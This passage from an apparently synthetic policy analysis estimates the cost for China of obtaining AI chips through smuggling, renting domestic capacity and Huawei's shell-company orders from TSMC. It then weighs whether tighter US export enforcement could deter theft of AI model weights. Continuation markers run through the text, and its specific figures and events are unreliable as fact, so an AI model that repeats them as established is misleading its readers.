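Unlike an ordinary smuggler, a state can smuggle chips at a loss. If the authorities seized four out of five shipments, the break-even price of an H100 server would be about $1.35 million. At that price, the 12,500 servers needed for 100,000 H100e would cost about $17 billion, compared with $5 billion at the $400,000 price typical of 2024 and 2025. For 6,000 H100e, the cost would rise from $300 million to $1 billion. China could afford any of these sums for a top national priority.

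Finding enough sellers would be harder. To receive 12,500 servers at that rate of seizure, the state would have to order 62,500. Megaspeed and the pass-through company in the Super Micro case together bought about $7 billion of Nvidia hardware over several years, and both attracted investigators. An order more than twice as large would be very difficult to hide. Enforcement would therefore constrain a state more by persuading suppliers to refuse such orders than by only making smuggling expensive.

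State intelligence officers could also give smugglers false identities, warn them of investigations and recruit people inside suppliers. American officials already suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

The simplest option is to use chips already in China. A project that needed 100,000 H100e would take about 5% of the 1.86 million there at the end of 2025. Beijing is not publicly known to have requisitioned AI chips for such a project, but it could probably get them without seizing anything, by renting them or telling state-owned companies and universities to free up capacity. At American operating costs of about $1.41 an hour for an H200, running 100,000 H200s for a year would cost about $1.2 billion.

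Some of the smuggled chips would be hard to gather quickly. Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings that show the AI company Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Ownership this scattered would hinder training a successor much more than running the stolen model.

### Huawei and the two million dies

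Huawei's purchases from TSMC are the closest precedent for state-backed buying of AI chips on this scale. Despite American restrictions, Huawei allegedly used shell companies to trick TSMC into making about 2 million dies for its Ascend AI chips (more than 2 million, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). Huawei is formally a private company, and there is no public proof that officials ordered the scheme, but the company is central to the Chinese government's drive for self-sufficiency, which CSIS calls a "whole-of-nation effort".

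An Ascend 910B contains one of these dies and a 910C contains two. By ChinaTalk's figures, a 910B is worth about 0.34 H100e and a 910C about 0.77. Two million dies would therefore provide 670,000 to 770,000 H100e, depending on which chips Huawei made. That is at least as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

The episode also means that much of the "domestic" supply in the projection may rely on dies made by TSMC. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs up to the end of 2025, which together contain 1.9 million dies. SMIC made some of them, but TSMC delivered enough to have supplied nearly all. If enforcement had stopped this scheme at the start, China's stock of legal and domestic chips might have been much closer to 500,000 H100e than to 1.2 million, unless SMIC had made up the shortfall.

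TSMC stopped production for the shell companies as soon as it discovered the fraud, but Huawei kept the dies it had already received. The scheme would be harder to repeat now. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule narrows the ways a chip factory can show that an unfamiliar customer's design falls outside the controls.

The Soviet Union faced similar restrictions during the Cold War under CoCom, a group of Western countries that coordinated their export controls. The Soviets evaded these controls through smuggling, espionage and shipments through third countries. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that the Soviet Union fell behind for reasons other than a failure to obtain key technologies. China is better placed than the Soviet Union was. CSIS notes that the controlled goods of the Cold War were often large and slow to change, and that American trade with the Soviet Union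 consisted mostly of grain.

### Tighter enforcement as a penalty for theft

The United States could also threaten to tighten enforcement if China stole a model. The threat would deter China only if China expected a substantial loss soon after the theft and believed it could avoid that loss by not stealing. Tighter enforcement against smuggling does not meet these conditions well.

Smuggling is already illegal, so Washington would be threatening to enforce its existing law properly. It could strengthen that threat only by holding back enforcement now, which would let China build up the stock of chips it would later use to run the model. At the 2025 rate, each year of waiting would add 480,000 H100e to that stock, almost five times the upper estimate for a large research effort.

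Prosecutions would also take too long. Charges in the American cases have usually come more than two years after the alleged scheme began, but a stolen model might lose its advantage in eight months. Administrative action can be quicker. BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the pass-through company long before prosecutors brought charges, according to Epoch AI.

New rules can affect suppliers within weeks. According to Nanos and colleagues, after the November 2026 rule Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. But once a government has imposed a measure, it can no longer use that measure as a threat.

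That leaves fewer penalties than one might expect from the long list of export controls. Washington could stop licensing H200 sales, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the sales were allowed, and Nvidia has now ended the shipments. Washington could also bring back the suspended rule on affiliates of listed companies. The strongest remaining option is probably to restrict China's access to rented computing power. Ending all rentals would have removed about 36% of the computing power available to China at the end of 2025, three times the effect of an 80% cut in smuggling over eight months.

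The November rule lets BIS use that lever, because large rentals to Chinese companies now need a licence. Washington could grant some of these licences and warn that it would withdraw them after a theft, but Chinese companies would keep access to American chips in the meantime. If BIS refuses nearly all applications from the start, it would limit China's computing power sooner but would have little access left to withdraw after a theft.

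China could retaliate as well. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to China to restart Chinese shipments of essential materials. Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to strict controls. A penalty that the United States might withdraw in the next round of trade talks is unlikely to deter a state that values the model highly.

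Strict controls may even make theft more attractive, because a country short of chips gains more from stealing a model instead of training its own than a country with plenty. This is not a good reason to abandon the controls, since the chips they block would help a thief run the stolen model or build its successor. But tighter chip enforcement makes it more important for developers to protect their weights.
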